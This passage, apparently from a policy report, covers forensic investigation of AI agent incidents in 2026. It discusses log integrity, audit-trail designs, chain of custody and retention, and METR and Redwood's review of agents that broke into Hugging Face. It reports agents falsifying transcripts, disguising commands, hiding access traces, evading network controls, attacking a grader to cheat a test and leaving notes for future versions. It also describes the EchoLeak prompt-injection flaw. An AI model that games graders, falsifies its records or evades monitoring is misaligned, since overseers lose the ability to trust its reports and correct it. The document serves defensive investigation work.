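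The log is the same in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both. The claim is true in only one of them, so the auditor can never confirm it. Signatures, hash chains and witnesses don't help, because they cover only the entries that the firm submitted.

The claim is easier to disprove than to confirm. An auditor can disprove it by finding one email in the mail gateway's log that no approval covers, provided the record of approvals is independent and complete. To confirm it, the auditor needs an independent record that would have shown any unapproved email.

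### Logs that are intact and false

A log can also be wrong when it is first written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* with a harness, the software that runs an agent and normally writes its transcript. They gave the harness a hash chain, then made it omit the model's reply in 14 runs and, in another 14, add a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs. It worked as intended, because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

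Records can be misleading without anyone intending it. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects a model's reply if it contains several tool calls at once, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent had dropped replies for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 ordinary runs with one model, although the transcripts looked complete.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, found that the agents in the Hugging Face case had themselves falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, always on a small scale.

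Reading more carefully is a poor defence. Dai and colleagues gave three AI models and a group of people a mixture of genuine records and copies with one careful alteration:

| Reader | Altered copies recognised | Genuine records wrongly called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

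Gemini caught the most alterations largely because it readily flagged transcripts, whether or not they had been altered. Newer models may do better, but a skilfully altered transcript may contain no evidence of the change.

### Comparing independent records

Investigators should therefore compare an agent's transcript with records the agent could not reach. The most useful are usually the developer's network logs and the logs of the system that received the agent's requests. The federal guidance of October 2026 also recommends that developers keep agents away from logs and monitors. According to National Law Review, it calls for people to verify key facts and for models from a different family to cross-check them.

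A disagreement between the records is often informative in itself:

| Transcript | Developer's network log | Recipient's log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action present | Present | Present | The action happened |
| Absent | Present | Present | The transcript is incomplete |
| Present | Absent | Absent | The action failed before leaving the developer's system, or the transcript is false |
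| Absent | Absent | Present | The agent used another route, or someone else acted |

The case in the last row is the hardest to resolve, and an escaped agent would also produce it by avoiding the network controls and falsifying its transcript. A shared account makes it even harder to resolve, as in the example of the fourth email.

Approvals need the same treatment. In another of Zhao's examples, the agent's chat interface recorded that a user had confirmed an email to a press address, but the server that issues permissions had no matching approval. The user may have clicked "confirm", but the only evidence is a record written by the agent's own software, and the firm's policy required approval through the server.

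Dai and colleagues measured how well such comparisons work. They kept a ledger outside the harness that recorded the messages it exchanged with the model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. Ledger entries missing from the transcript suggested omissions, while anything that appeared only in the transcript suggested an invention. On 84 runs, with all the rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations. The check for inventions raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered transcripts. The check for omissions flagged 15 of them, all because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls.

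In an earlier set of runs, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 genuine records under the exceptions the researchers had listed beforehand. After they added more exceptions for the harnesses' normal behaviour, it flagged only one genuine record. Investigators are therefore likely to see false alarms at first when they work with an unfamiliar harness. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so nobody knows how the method would perform on days of activity by hundreds of cooperating agents.

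The ledger has to record actions as well as messages. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues changed a failing software test's result to a pass before it reached the model or the transcript, so the ledger's copy of the messages also showed a pass. But the ledger had separately recorded the test program's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed.

The model supplier's records can provide another check on the ledger. In the 84 runs, the supplier's copies of all 708 model calls matched the ledger exactly. This check would help a bank that runs an agent on another company's model. It would help much less with the tests that went wrong in 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own models. In such cases, the affected party's log may be the only record the developer could not have altered.

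Recipients can also use their logs to correct honest mistakes. If the Medicare portal's log of the files it had sent was detailed enough, it could have revealed much sooner that OpenAI's first email to Services Australia was wrong about credentials.

If traffic is encrypted, a network log may show where a message went and how large it was, but not its contents. The log is also independent of the agent only while the agent has no control over the machine that writes it, and the developer has to confirm this in each case.

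### Proposals for agent audit trails

Several research groups have proposed logging systems for agents. An operator could instead keep its own signed hash chain, which is simpler, so a proposed system is worth adopting only if it improves on that without unreasonable expense or overhead.

The Agent Flight Recorder has the most detailed measurements. It turns each action into a structured entry, chains the entries, gathers them into Merkle trees and publishes each root on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Bindschaedler and colleagues tried four kinds of tampering, each at ten places in a log of 10,000 events:

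| Tampering | Caught by hash chain | With Merkle trees added | With published roots added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swap two entries | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Keep a second version of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The hash chain did not detect changes to the final entry because no later entry depended on it. Only the published roots exposed a second version of the log. Any outside party that kept the roots should also be able to detect a second version, but the researchers didn't test this.

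The recorder takes about 48 microseconds and uses 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for ordinary logging. If a developer's agents take a billion actions a day, recording a day's actions takes one processor core about 13 hours and uses half a terabyte of storage, which is trivial for a company of that size.

Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing one root for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At a billion events a day, even the low-cost network would come to about $23,000 daily. But the cost depends on the number of roots, not the number of events, so a developer that combined all its agents' activity into one root a minute would pay about $3 a day on the low-cost network, or $9,900 on Ethereum.

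The main advantage of a blockchain is that the parties to a dispute don't need to have agreed on an intermediary beforehand. This advantage is small when a developer reports to a regulator, because the regulator can name the witnesses in advance. It might be larger between an American developer and a Chinese victim who have no intermediary they both trust, although each side could also run its own witness.

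*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes blockchain records in response to the Hugging Face incident but does not test their performance or security. Brömme accepts that timestamp services or transparency logs could do a similar job. He also warns that the order in which records reach a blockchain may reflect fees and delays rather than the order of events, so a reliable timeline needs its own sequence numbers.

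Some of the recorder's most useful features, such as its structured entries, don't involve a blockchain. In an invented incident, a text search of ordinary logs for one safety check returned 79 matches, only one of which was correct. A search of the structured entries returned only the correct match. However, the recorder deliberately leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly for confidentiality. This would be a serious gap in a case like the Philadelphia tip, where the model's intention mattered. A developer could log a hash of the reasoning and disclose the text only when an investigator needs it.

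Other proposals make smaller additions. *NovaFabric* (2026) packages a whole agent run with a signature, a trusted timestamp and a place in a Merkle log. These parts are all well established, but a sealed package would be convenient to hand to an investigator. *aiAuthZ* keeps its log away from the agent's machine. It can also erase the contents of old entries while keeping their hashes, so a company could delete personal data without breaking the chain.

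Hardware attestation is the most interesting addition because it addresses missing entries. A protected part of a processor runs a program and issues a signed statement identifying that program. If a developer ran its network gateway this way, an outsider could check that the gateway was using the published recording software, instead of trusting the developer that nobody had switched the recording off. An agent that found a route around the gateway would still escape the log, and a stolen hardware key would make the signed statements unreliable.

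Bindschaedler and colleagues leave attestation for future work, so they have no figures for its overhead. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes logging agents' actions at the operating-system level, cites a slowdown of about 4% for an older append-only log built into trusted hardware. That figure comes from groups of servers designed to survive faults, so it is only a rough guide to the overhead for AI agents.

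The outside ledger that Dai and colleagues built probably gives the most benefit for the effort and storage it takes. Its core is about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each transcript format. It needs slightly more storage than the transcripts it checks, or nearly three times as much in the version they ran. The ledger caught omissions and inventions that a plain signed log would have preserved. A developer should build such a ledger first, then send its root every minute to witnesses outside the company, so the developer can't quietly rewrite it either.

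## Custody of the evidence

A published hash doesn't help an investigator if nobody kept the log. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI's responders had to shut the agents out of the company's package server without destroying the evidence. OpenAI says they took the server offline and preserved its storage.

Saving evidence begins a chain of custody, a record of who held the evidence, when, and what they did to it. A court or regulator uses this record to check that a file is the one originally collected and that nobody has altered it since.

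### From a server to a regulator's file

With a full chain of custody, the contents of such a server would reach a regulator like this:

1. **Freeze.** Responders cut the server's network connection but leave it running while they save its memory. Switching it off first would wipe the memory, which may hold running programs and decrypted passwords. They also suspend any automatic deletion.
2. **Copy.** A technician makes an image of the disk, meaning an exact copy that includes the folder structure and the remains of deleted files. Everyone then works on duplicates of the image.
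3. **Hash.** The technician hashes the image and each file in it, and sends the hashes to someone outside the team.
4. **Seal.** The technician encrypts the image, puts it in write-once storage and gives the key to a different person.
5. **Record each transfer.** Whoever hands over a copy writes down the recipient, the time and the purpose. The recipient recomputes the hash and signs.
6. **Limit access.** Only named investigators can open a working copy, and the storage system logs each time they do.

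Unlike a blood sample, a digital file can be checked for changes despite a two-day gap in the record of its transfers, if an outsider received a hash of it beforehand. But the hash can't show whether the file was altered before the hash was made. Agents had controlled OpenAI's server since 26 June, so they had nine days to alter its contents before anyone preserved the evidence.

It is also easy to copy too little. From 8 July, OpenAI's agents wrote messages to each other in the names of folders, so a backup of the files alone would have missed them. METR had to use reconstructed times for these messages, and those times may be slightly wrong. The agents also shared one set of credentials for the server, so a log that lists only the account can't show which agent did what.

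Minor cases don't need all this effort. For a single stray web form, an engineer needs only a few minutes to export the transcript, hash it and note who received it.

### What an investigation needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* links each type of record to the causes it can reveal. The federal guidance of October 2026 covers much of the same material and adds rejected actions and intermediate checkpoints, according to National Law Review.

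| Evidence | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Transcript, including reasoning | What the agent did and what it seemed to be trying to do |
| Rejected actions and tool calls | What the agent attempted before a control stopped it |
| Tool, host and network logs | Which commands really ran, what came back and what left the system |
| System prompt, task and settings | Which limits the operator set, and how much randomness the model used |
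| Change log | What the developer had recently altered in the training or the scaffolding |
| Environment image | Which files, software and weaknesses the agent could find |
| Exact weights or checkpoint | Whether the same model does the same thing again, and whether other versions do |

Investigators can easily overlook an agent's rejected actions because those actions leave no trace on anyone else's system. But the attempts can show that the agent tried a forbidden route several times before it found an open one, which makes an innocent explanation less likely.

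The host log matters because a transcript may show a different command from the one the agent ran. METR found that agents had worked out how to run one command while appearing to run another. The system prompt can matter as much. In the Philadelphia case, it showed that Anthropic had not told its model to avoid submitting forms.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment. The weights keep changing during reinforcement learning, so a version that misbehaved may no longer exist the next day unless somebody saved it. A change log helps to explain how the model came to behave as it did. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI needed more than transcripts to conclude that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused this in combination.

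EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant, shows how missing records limit an outside investigation. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and the public notices describe what happened but not why Copilot complied. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* lists what an outside investigator would still need: the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and a record of how Microsoft changed its defences.

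Good containment can also destroy evidence. The federal agencies recommend single-use infrastructure, in which each run gets a fresh machine that the operator later discards. This stops an agent from leaving things behind for the next one, but the discarded machine may contain the only copy of the agent's working files. To preserve them, the operator can have software save an image of the machine before it is deleted whenever a monitor flags a run.

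### Why a run may not happen again

An investigator who has everything in the table may still be unable to reproduce the run.

A model chooses each token (a word or fragment of a word) partly at random. Saving the random seed, the number that determines these choices, removes most of the randomness but not all. Computers round their results, so the order of a calculation can affect the answer. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 comes to 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 comes to 1. On the chips that run AI models, the order can depend on which other requests the chip is handling. The resulting tiny difference can change which token the model chooses when the choice is close.

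A rerun is less likely to match the original exactly when the run is long. If a rerun has a 99.99% chance of matching the original at each token, its chance of matching all of a 10,000-token run is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. For 100,000 tokens, the chance is about 0.005%.

The agent's surroundings change too. A repaired website responds differently, and nobody should send an agent to attack the live site again. In the Hugging Face case, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so what one agent did depended on what others had written moments earlier. Investigators could give a single agent its original messages, but if they restarted all 1,200, the conversation would soon diverge from the original.

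Even without an exact repeat, they can learn a lot by replaying the recorded commands in a copy of the environment, without running the model, to see what each command did. The agencies recommend a similar replay before a developer restarts its agents, to check that the new controls would have caught the incident.

Investigators can also restart the model many times from just before the crucial decision. If it breaks the rule in 30 of 100 restarts, it has a strong tendency to do so in that situation. If it breaks the rule in none of the 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, which is far too high for a developer that runs millions of agents.

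### How long records last

The main retention rules cover different things and start at different moments.

| Rule or demand | What to keep | How long | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Automatic logs of high-risk systems, as far as the provider or deployer controls them | At least 6 months | From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU Code of Practice | Documentation of the information gathered on serious incidents | At least 5 years from the incident or the documentation, whichever is later | Voluntary |
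| Proposed CIRCIA rule | Technical evidence, logs and communications about reported incidents | 2 years | Not final |
| US federal guidance | Weights, checkpoints, environments, logs and rejected actions | As far as the investigation requires | Voluntary |
| 15 US states' letter to OpenAI | Eleven categories of material about the Hugging Face case and related matters | No end date | Sent 3 August 2026 |

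The AI Act's six-month retention period applies to routine logs, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. The longer periods in the Code and the proposed CIRCIA rule help only after someone has recognised an incident. A manager at the security company Logically gave Infosecurity Magazine the example of a company that discovers an incident after 60 days but keeps only 30 days of records.

In the state letter, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states asked OpenAI to preserve "all materials relating in any way" to the intrusion, the unreleased model, earlier unauthorised access, and any case in which an agent had apparently left notes for future versions of itself. The request also covered everything about the safety of any evaluation of OpenAI's models, which could include a large part of the company's research records.

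A letter isn't a court order, but the attorneys general warned that OpenAI could face sanctions in a later lawsuit if it failed to preserve the material. US federal courts can impose the harshest sanctions for lost electronic evidence only with proof that a party meant to keep it from its opponent. The warning therefore discourages deliberate deletion more than carelessly letting records expire. Three weeks later Alabama, one of the 15 states, subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

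None of these demands can recover a record that has already expired. Consider the Medicare portal, which OpenAI's model entered on 19 June 2026. The dates below come from Information Age, and the retention periods are assumptions for the sake of the example:

- With 30-day logs, the portal's record of the intrusion would have expired on 19 July. OpenAI's security team had documented the case by 12 August, more than three weeks too late.
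- With 90-day logs, the record would have expired on 17 September. Services Australia's staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, so they would have had two days to save it. They did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.
- With six-month logs, they would have had until 19 December.

The security executive writing in TechRadar says 90 days is a typical limit for keeping logs. Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had entered three companies' systems, so 90-day logs at those companies could have expired by then.

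OpenAI's August review could find the Medicare case only because the company had kept the runs for more than 30 days. OpenAI's chief strategy officer agreed at an Australian inquiry that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, Information Age reported.

Past detection delays are a poor guide to how long to keep transcripts. If a developer keeps transcripts for six months, a search can't find an incident from eight months ago, so six months will always seem long enough based on the longest delay the developer knows about.

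GovAI recommends that governments specify what evidence frontier developers must preserve. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering extending its log-management guidance to forensic evidence from AI systems. For now, each developer largely decides for itself what to preserve.

### Who should hold the evidence

The developer is the natural custodian of most of the evidence because it has the transcripts and the weights, knows how to read them and already guards them. But its own conduct is in question, and even an honest developer may delete evidence, for example because an engineer needs the disk space.

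A deployer often holds the only good record of what its agent did inside its systems and what permissions it gave the agent. Some customers have agreements under which the model's developer stores none of their data, so if they don't keep their own transcripts, there may be none. When vendors hold the records, the deployer needs a right to get them. ExecutiveGov reported that participants in NIST's May workshop wanted contracts to include audit rights and commitments on evidence.

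Affected parties can also look after evidence well. According to Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm*, Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 events within hours, using an open-weight model on its own machines so that the stolen credentials never left its environment.

Companies outside the dispute hold some of the evidence. The forensics firm Asymmetric Security found that OpenAI's agents had collected data from 55 websites using temporary email inboxes and private accounts on Urlquery, a service that scans webpages for malware. The agents then deleted access records or left them inaccessible, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*. The firm couldn't tell whether the agents meant to hide their activity or were working around the limits of a test. A developer that finds such accounts should ask the service that same day to preserve its records, because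 the service has no other reason to keep them.

A neutral third party, such as a forensic firm or an escrow company, has less reason to conceal or destroy embarrassing evidence. But it needs the developer's help to interpret what it holds, and it is less neutral if the developer pays it and can replace it. A regulator has legal powers and no product to protect, but it would struggle with the volume of data. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) for possible misalignment incidents and spending more than $500,000 a day to do so.

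No single custodian is good at everything, so it makes sense to divide custody. Each party should keep its own originals, the developer should keep the weights, and a neutral third party should hold sealed copies of the transcripts and logs from serious incidents. The regulator should receive the hashes and the evidence it needs for its file, and it needs the power to demand the rest.

### The comparison with air accidents

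After an air accident in the US, the airline must preserve the wreckage and all records, including the flight recorders, until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes custody. Before then, people may move the wreckage only to rescue someone, to prevent further damage to it or to protect the public. If they move it, they should sketch or photograph its original position where possible. Once it has custody, the NTSB reads the recorders itself.

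The EU AI Act has a weaker version of this rule for high-risk systems. After a serious incident, a provider that is investigating must inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The provider may then make the change, and the authorities do not take custody of the system.

The exceptions in the aviation rule suit AI well. A developer should be free to stop an agent immediately, just as rescuers can cut open a fuselage, as long as it first records the state of the system where it safely can. Aviation also loses evidence when recorders overwrite it. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder stored only two hours of sound and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the accident.

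A developer can easily copy its files, so it can hand over the evidence and carry on working. But investigators can't tell from a copy whether other versions exist, whereas a plane crash leaves only one set of wreckage, and they can see if part of it is missing.

Model weights are also much more dangerous to move than wreckage. A thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards, and nobody can get the copy back. According to The Vanguard USA, the federal agencies tell operators to pay particular attention to any channel through which someone could copy weights. A transfer to investigators is such a channel, so weights should normally stay with the developer.

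An agent may still be acting when investigators arrive, whereas a crash is usually over. Saving a server's memory can take several minutes, during which an agent could copy more data or delete its traces. Responders should therefore cut the server's network connection before saving its memory, even though they may lose some evidence, such as the agent's live exchanges with an outside server. If they can't isolate the server, they should switch it off and accept the loss of its memory.

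AI also lacks an equivalent of the NTSB. In September 2026, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member federal board that would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks, ExecutiveGov reported. Without such a body, a duty to preserve evidence until an investigator arrives could last indefinitely.

### The case against keeping everything

Transcripts can contain medical questions, business plans and other people's emails. In May 2025, a US judge hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had asked it to delete. The people in those conversations had no part in the lawsuit. The order stopped applying to new conversations that September.

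EU data-protection law lets organisations keep personal data only for as long as they need them for a stated purpose, and it gives people a right to erasure. It makes exceptions for legal duties and legal claims, so a developer has a stronger legal basis for keeping incident records if a specific law requires it than if it just wants to keep everything in case it is needed. Legislators can't require unlimited retention, however. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a law that made phone companies retain records of nearly everyone's communications.

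The privacy objection is strong for customers' conversations but much weaker for tests, where most of the 2026 incidents happened. A test transcript usually contains no customer data, although an agent that breaks into a system may collect other people's data.

Developers also worry about trade secrets, since a model's raw reasoning could help competitors train their own models. This concern justifies restricting who sees the records, but not deleting them.

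The archive is a security risk. One OpenAI agent posted 14 Hugging Face users' credentials to the message board, so any copy of the board contains them. A large store of transcripts may also describe how to break into named organisations that have not yet fixed the flaws. This risk declines as organisations change their passwords and fix the flaws, whereas a medical conversation remains sensitive for decades.

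There are four main ways to reduce these risks:

- **Redaction.** *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests redacted logs in reports and fuller ones for investigators who need them. Replacing each name with the same placeholder throughout lets a reader follow who did what. The developer should keep the sealed original, in case someone disputes what it removed.
- **Access on the developer's premises.** Investigators can test the weights or read sensitive transcripts without taking them away, as METR did with transcripts in August. A hash of the weights from the day of the incident lets them check the stored file, but they also need to confirm that the model they are testing runs from that file.
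- **Sealed copies.** A third party stores encrypted evidence it can't read. The key can be split so that any two of the developer, the third party and the regulator can open it together. The developer then can't block an investigation alone, and a thief who robs only one of them gets nothing readable.
- **Tiered retention.** The developer keeps records longer when they are more likely to matter.

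Some tiered retention already exists. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes adding longer periods for riskier uses, such as agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions.

The incidents of 2026 suggest adding another retention tier for tests and training runs in which agents have tools. Developers should keep those transcripts for at least a year, since Anthropic took six to eight months to find its January break-in. They could keep flagged runs for two years, and confirmed incidents, along with the model weights, for five. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, storing 50 petabytes would cost about $1 million a month, which is what OpenAI spends on two days of searching.

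Customers' ordinary runs would still be deleted after 30 days. If an agent misbehaves during one of them and neither a monitor nor a person detects it within that time, the developer will probably have nothing left to investigate. This is a drawback of protecting privacy, and better monitoring would reduce it more safely than archiving everyone's conversations.

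## Checking whether a report is true and complete

Most readers of an incident report can't see the logs behind it, even if someone has preserved them carefully. They have only the account of the company whose agent misbehaved.

Some statements in such an account are more credible than others. A company rarely invents facts that embarrass it, so OpenAI's admission that staff saw the agents' message board in May is credible. Dates that an outsider can check are also fairly credible. Hugging Face had its own logs of the break-in, so OpenAI would have taken a large risk by misdating it.

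A company's statement that it found nothing is much weaker evidence, because it may follow a month's search or a quick look. OpenAI made such a statement when it mistakenly assured Services Australia about credentials. Readers should look for a description of the search. For example, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 test runs to find its first three incidents.

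The absence of a report is harder to interpret. Suppose a developer has a 50% chance of a serious incident in any quarter and publishes 90% of its incidents. After a quarter without a report, the chance that an incident occurred falls to about 9%. If the developer publishes only 20% of its incidents, the chance is still about 44%. Readers don't know what share a developer publishes, so they can learn little from a quarter without a report.

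A company that reports no incidents may be hiding one, or it may not have looked. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that AI companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. Economists' argument that companies will end up disclosing voluntarily may therefore not hold, because it requires readers to know that each company has something to report. In that argument, readers assume the worst about a silent company, so a company with a minor incident gains by publishing it. Readers then think even worse of the companies that are still silent, so the one with the next least serious incident publishes too, and so on.

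### Accurate reports that mislead

A report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. The Hugging Face case provides an example of each of the main ways:

| Problem | Example | What the company could add |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | An account of the attack on Hugging Face leaves out what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems afterwards | A list of the questions that nobody examined |
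| Chosen dates | An account that starts on 26 June leaves out what staff saw on 26 May | The reason for choosing each date |
| Omitted incidents | A full account of this case leaves out the malicious packages on RubyGems | The number of incidents it found and the number it published |
| Unexplained redactions | A missing passage about a model's training could protect a trade secret or conceal the cause | The type of information missing, and whether it affects the conclusions |

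None of these is necessarily dishonest. Every investigation has to stop somewhere, and some details would help attackers or competitors. But a reader who doesn't know where the investigators stopped may assume they looked further and found nothing.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best available test of outside checking. Two METR staff and Redwood's chief scientist worked on OpenAI's premises for six days between 29 July and 16 August, and published their findings on 26 August. They took no payment, but METR estimates that they used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

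OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, six of which resembled ones that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was a fair question, but also the one most likely to shift some of the blame away from OpenAI's model. The test probably did contribute. Its makers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and an agent with an impossible task has a strong reason to look for a way to cheat.

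METR had published its proposal in late July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the access and the questions that METR considered necessary. OpenAI granted some of this:

| METR's proposal | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | The team could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents |
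| See complete transcripts or environments | The team received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of the message board |
| Interview staff | The team spoke with nine researchers in some depth |
| Search training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| Judge whether the planned fixes would work | Out of scope |

### What the investigation added

In July, OpenAI said that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated grader worked so that they could fool it. A developer that believed OpenAI's account might guard its test answers more closely but do nothing about the grader.

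The evidence for the new account is good but not conclusive. AI tools classified 100 agents by motive, labelling about 60 as mainly trying to understand the grader and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

They also found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

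The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own conduct, including whether its staff should have stopped the agents sooner and whether its safeguards were adequate. It also did not examine how far the agents got into OpenAI's systems or whether they had used the message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face.

OpenAI also published its own report, based partly on the team's work. The team did not see that report before publication or check its claims. A reader who knows only that METR investigated could easily assume that METR confirmed OpenAI's version.

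### Checking the evidence itself

OpenAI first gave the team about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This method is risky because it finds only what the company already knows to look for. After the team described the gaps in its draft, OpenAI invited it back and supplied a much larger set.

The team then tested whether the new set was complete by taking 100 messages from the board at random and trying to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so the set contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

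A sample of 100 can miss a gap of a few per cent, but would almost certainly reveal a large one. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the test would not detect a case where a company had removed an agent's transcript and all its messages. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this, but an investigator could guard against it by comparing the transcripts with the victim's logs, or by checking the files against a hash that an outsider had held since before the investigation.

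The volume of evidence was a bigger problem. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three people working eight hours a day for six days have a total of 144 hours, enough to read about three transcripts of that length.

The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They say these agents were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, so their summaries may have been too charitable.

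GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the two models in the attack. METR found no case in which it lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have detected one. Future investigators should have a model from another company repeat at least some of the work. The developer would have to give that model access to its confidential transcripts, perhaps on a sealed machine, and the investigators and developer should agree on this in the terms of the investigation before it starts.

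### How independent was it?

One objection is that OpenAI controlled the terms. It chose the dates, the first batch of evidence and the computing budget, and it could redact the result. The team could not compel OpenAI to do anything. If OpenAI had refused to supply more transcripts in August, the team could only have reported the refusal.

METR also disclosed that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that its investigators knew a harsh report could discourage other companies from inviting them in. The investigators write that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

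This admission is to their credit, but readers can't tell which judgement calls it refers to. The pressure to secure another invitation probably affected emphasis and tone more than the main facts, since many people at OpenAI knew those facts and could have exposed a false one later. Anyone who needs another invitation would face this pressure, however honest they are.

The arrangement also had advantages. OpenAI agreed to it eight days after announcing the incident, while its own investigation was still under way. It shared more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and its staff made time for questions. It also raised the team's rate limit for its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The investigators consider this an excellent precedent.

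They also finished quickly, 36 days after OpenAI's announcement. By early December, 138 days after the announcement, the European Commission had much stronger powers but was still assessing the companies' replies.

The findings about what the agents did deserve a good deal of trust because the team had detailed evidence and explained its weaknesses. The investigation provides no evidence about how well OpenAI managed the incident.

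### The EU AI Office

A regulator can demand what METR had to ask for. The AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can first require documents and other information by a deadline under Article 91, and can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If the information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.

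The penalty for incomplete answers is especially useful against selective disclosure, because a selective answer may contain only true statements. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the AI Office can demand corrective steps, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) adds that the Commission can interview a company's staff and cut off its access to the EU market.

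OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their July incidents before announcing them, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). They also handed over documents voluntarily. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. The AI Office had judged the voluntary documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites the Euronews report.

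On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information", so "investigating" was a loose description of this stage. So far the Commission has not announced that either company broke the law.

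The AI Office sent both companies further questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which models were responsible and which incidents had taken place in Europe. According to ECO, Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Even if each report was accurate, the Commission couldn't tell how many incidents had gone unreported.

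Three things could limit what the AI Office achieves:

- **Legal reach.** A Commission spokesperson says the AI Act applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Four members of the European Parliament, including a lead negotiator of the Act, argue that the rules do not cover research, testing or development, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could instead treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks during internal research.
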